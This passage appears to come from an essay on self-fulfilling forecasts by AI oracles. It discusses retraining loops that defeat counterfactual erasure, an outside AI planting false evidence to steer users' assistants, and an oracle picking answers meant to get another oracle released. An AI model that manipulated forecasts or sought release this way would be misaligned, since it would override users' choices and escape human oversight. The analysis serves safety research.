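Where such tests are impossible, the forecaster has to rely on a model of cause and effect. Bengio and colleagues require their forecaster to assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. They also suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A forecaster might learn from such cases how persuasion works in general and then calculate what a user would think without it. However, different causal models can fit the same data and still give different predictions of what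 the user would think without persuasion. The answer then depends on the forecaster's initial assumptions, and an honest forecaster should report wide uncertainty.

### Forecasters that confirm one another

A forecaster with no stake in the outcome can still make a self-confirming forecast if other forecasters affect what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second's answer.

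Their fictional companies show how far this can go. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, and when one firm's forecast is hidden, people read the other's. For the company that would have made 6 without any forecasts, each oracle learns from cases that the other has influenced:

$$f_1 = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6f_2, \qquad f_2 = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6f_1.$$

If both oracles start at 6, retraining moves them to 7.8, 8.9, 9.5, and eventually 10.5, the same self-confirming value that erasure was supposed to prevent. Neither oracle has any incentive to reach that value, and each predicts correctly in the cases on which it is scored.

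Forecasts of preferences can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose users rate a messaging app at 0.2 if nobody else has it and at 0.9 if everyone does, rising steadily in between. Each user's assistant installs the app if it predicts a rating above 0.55, the value of the best alternative. If all the assistants expect others to install it, they all do, and the users are happy with it. If none of them expects this, none installs it, and the low forecasts are also correct. An outside AI could plant enough false evidence to make just over half the assistants install the app once. After that, users' genuine ratings would keep the forecasts high without further interference, even though the outside AI had chosen the app for them.

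The simplest remedy is to hide all the forecasts at the same time, using one shared coin flip. Both oracles would then learn to answer 6. This requires every important forecaster to take part, and a seller whose AI uses its own forecaster to choose which customers to contact has no reason to join.

A shared coin also might not be enough if the oracles reason about one another. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, a reader imagines an oracle that considers giving an answer designed to get an oracle released. If similar oracles think alike, its choice of that answer is evidence that another oracle has already given it, and therefore that someone may be about to release this one. This requires no communication, but it does require an oracle that chooses answers for their expected reward, which Bengio and colleagues try to avoid building.

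Bengio and colleagues also have a procedure for choosing between self-confirming forecasts. The forecaster predicts what would happen after each possible answer, and separate software looks for an answer that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, the software chooses by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, as in the hospital example, it can choose the answer that comes closest to being correct. This would at least let people see why the system favoured one outcome in the messaging example. But their safety guarantee covers only one forecaster, and they leave open whether it still holds when several interact.
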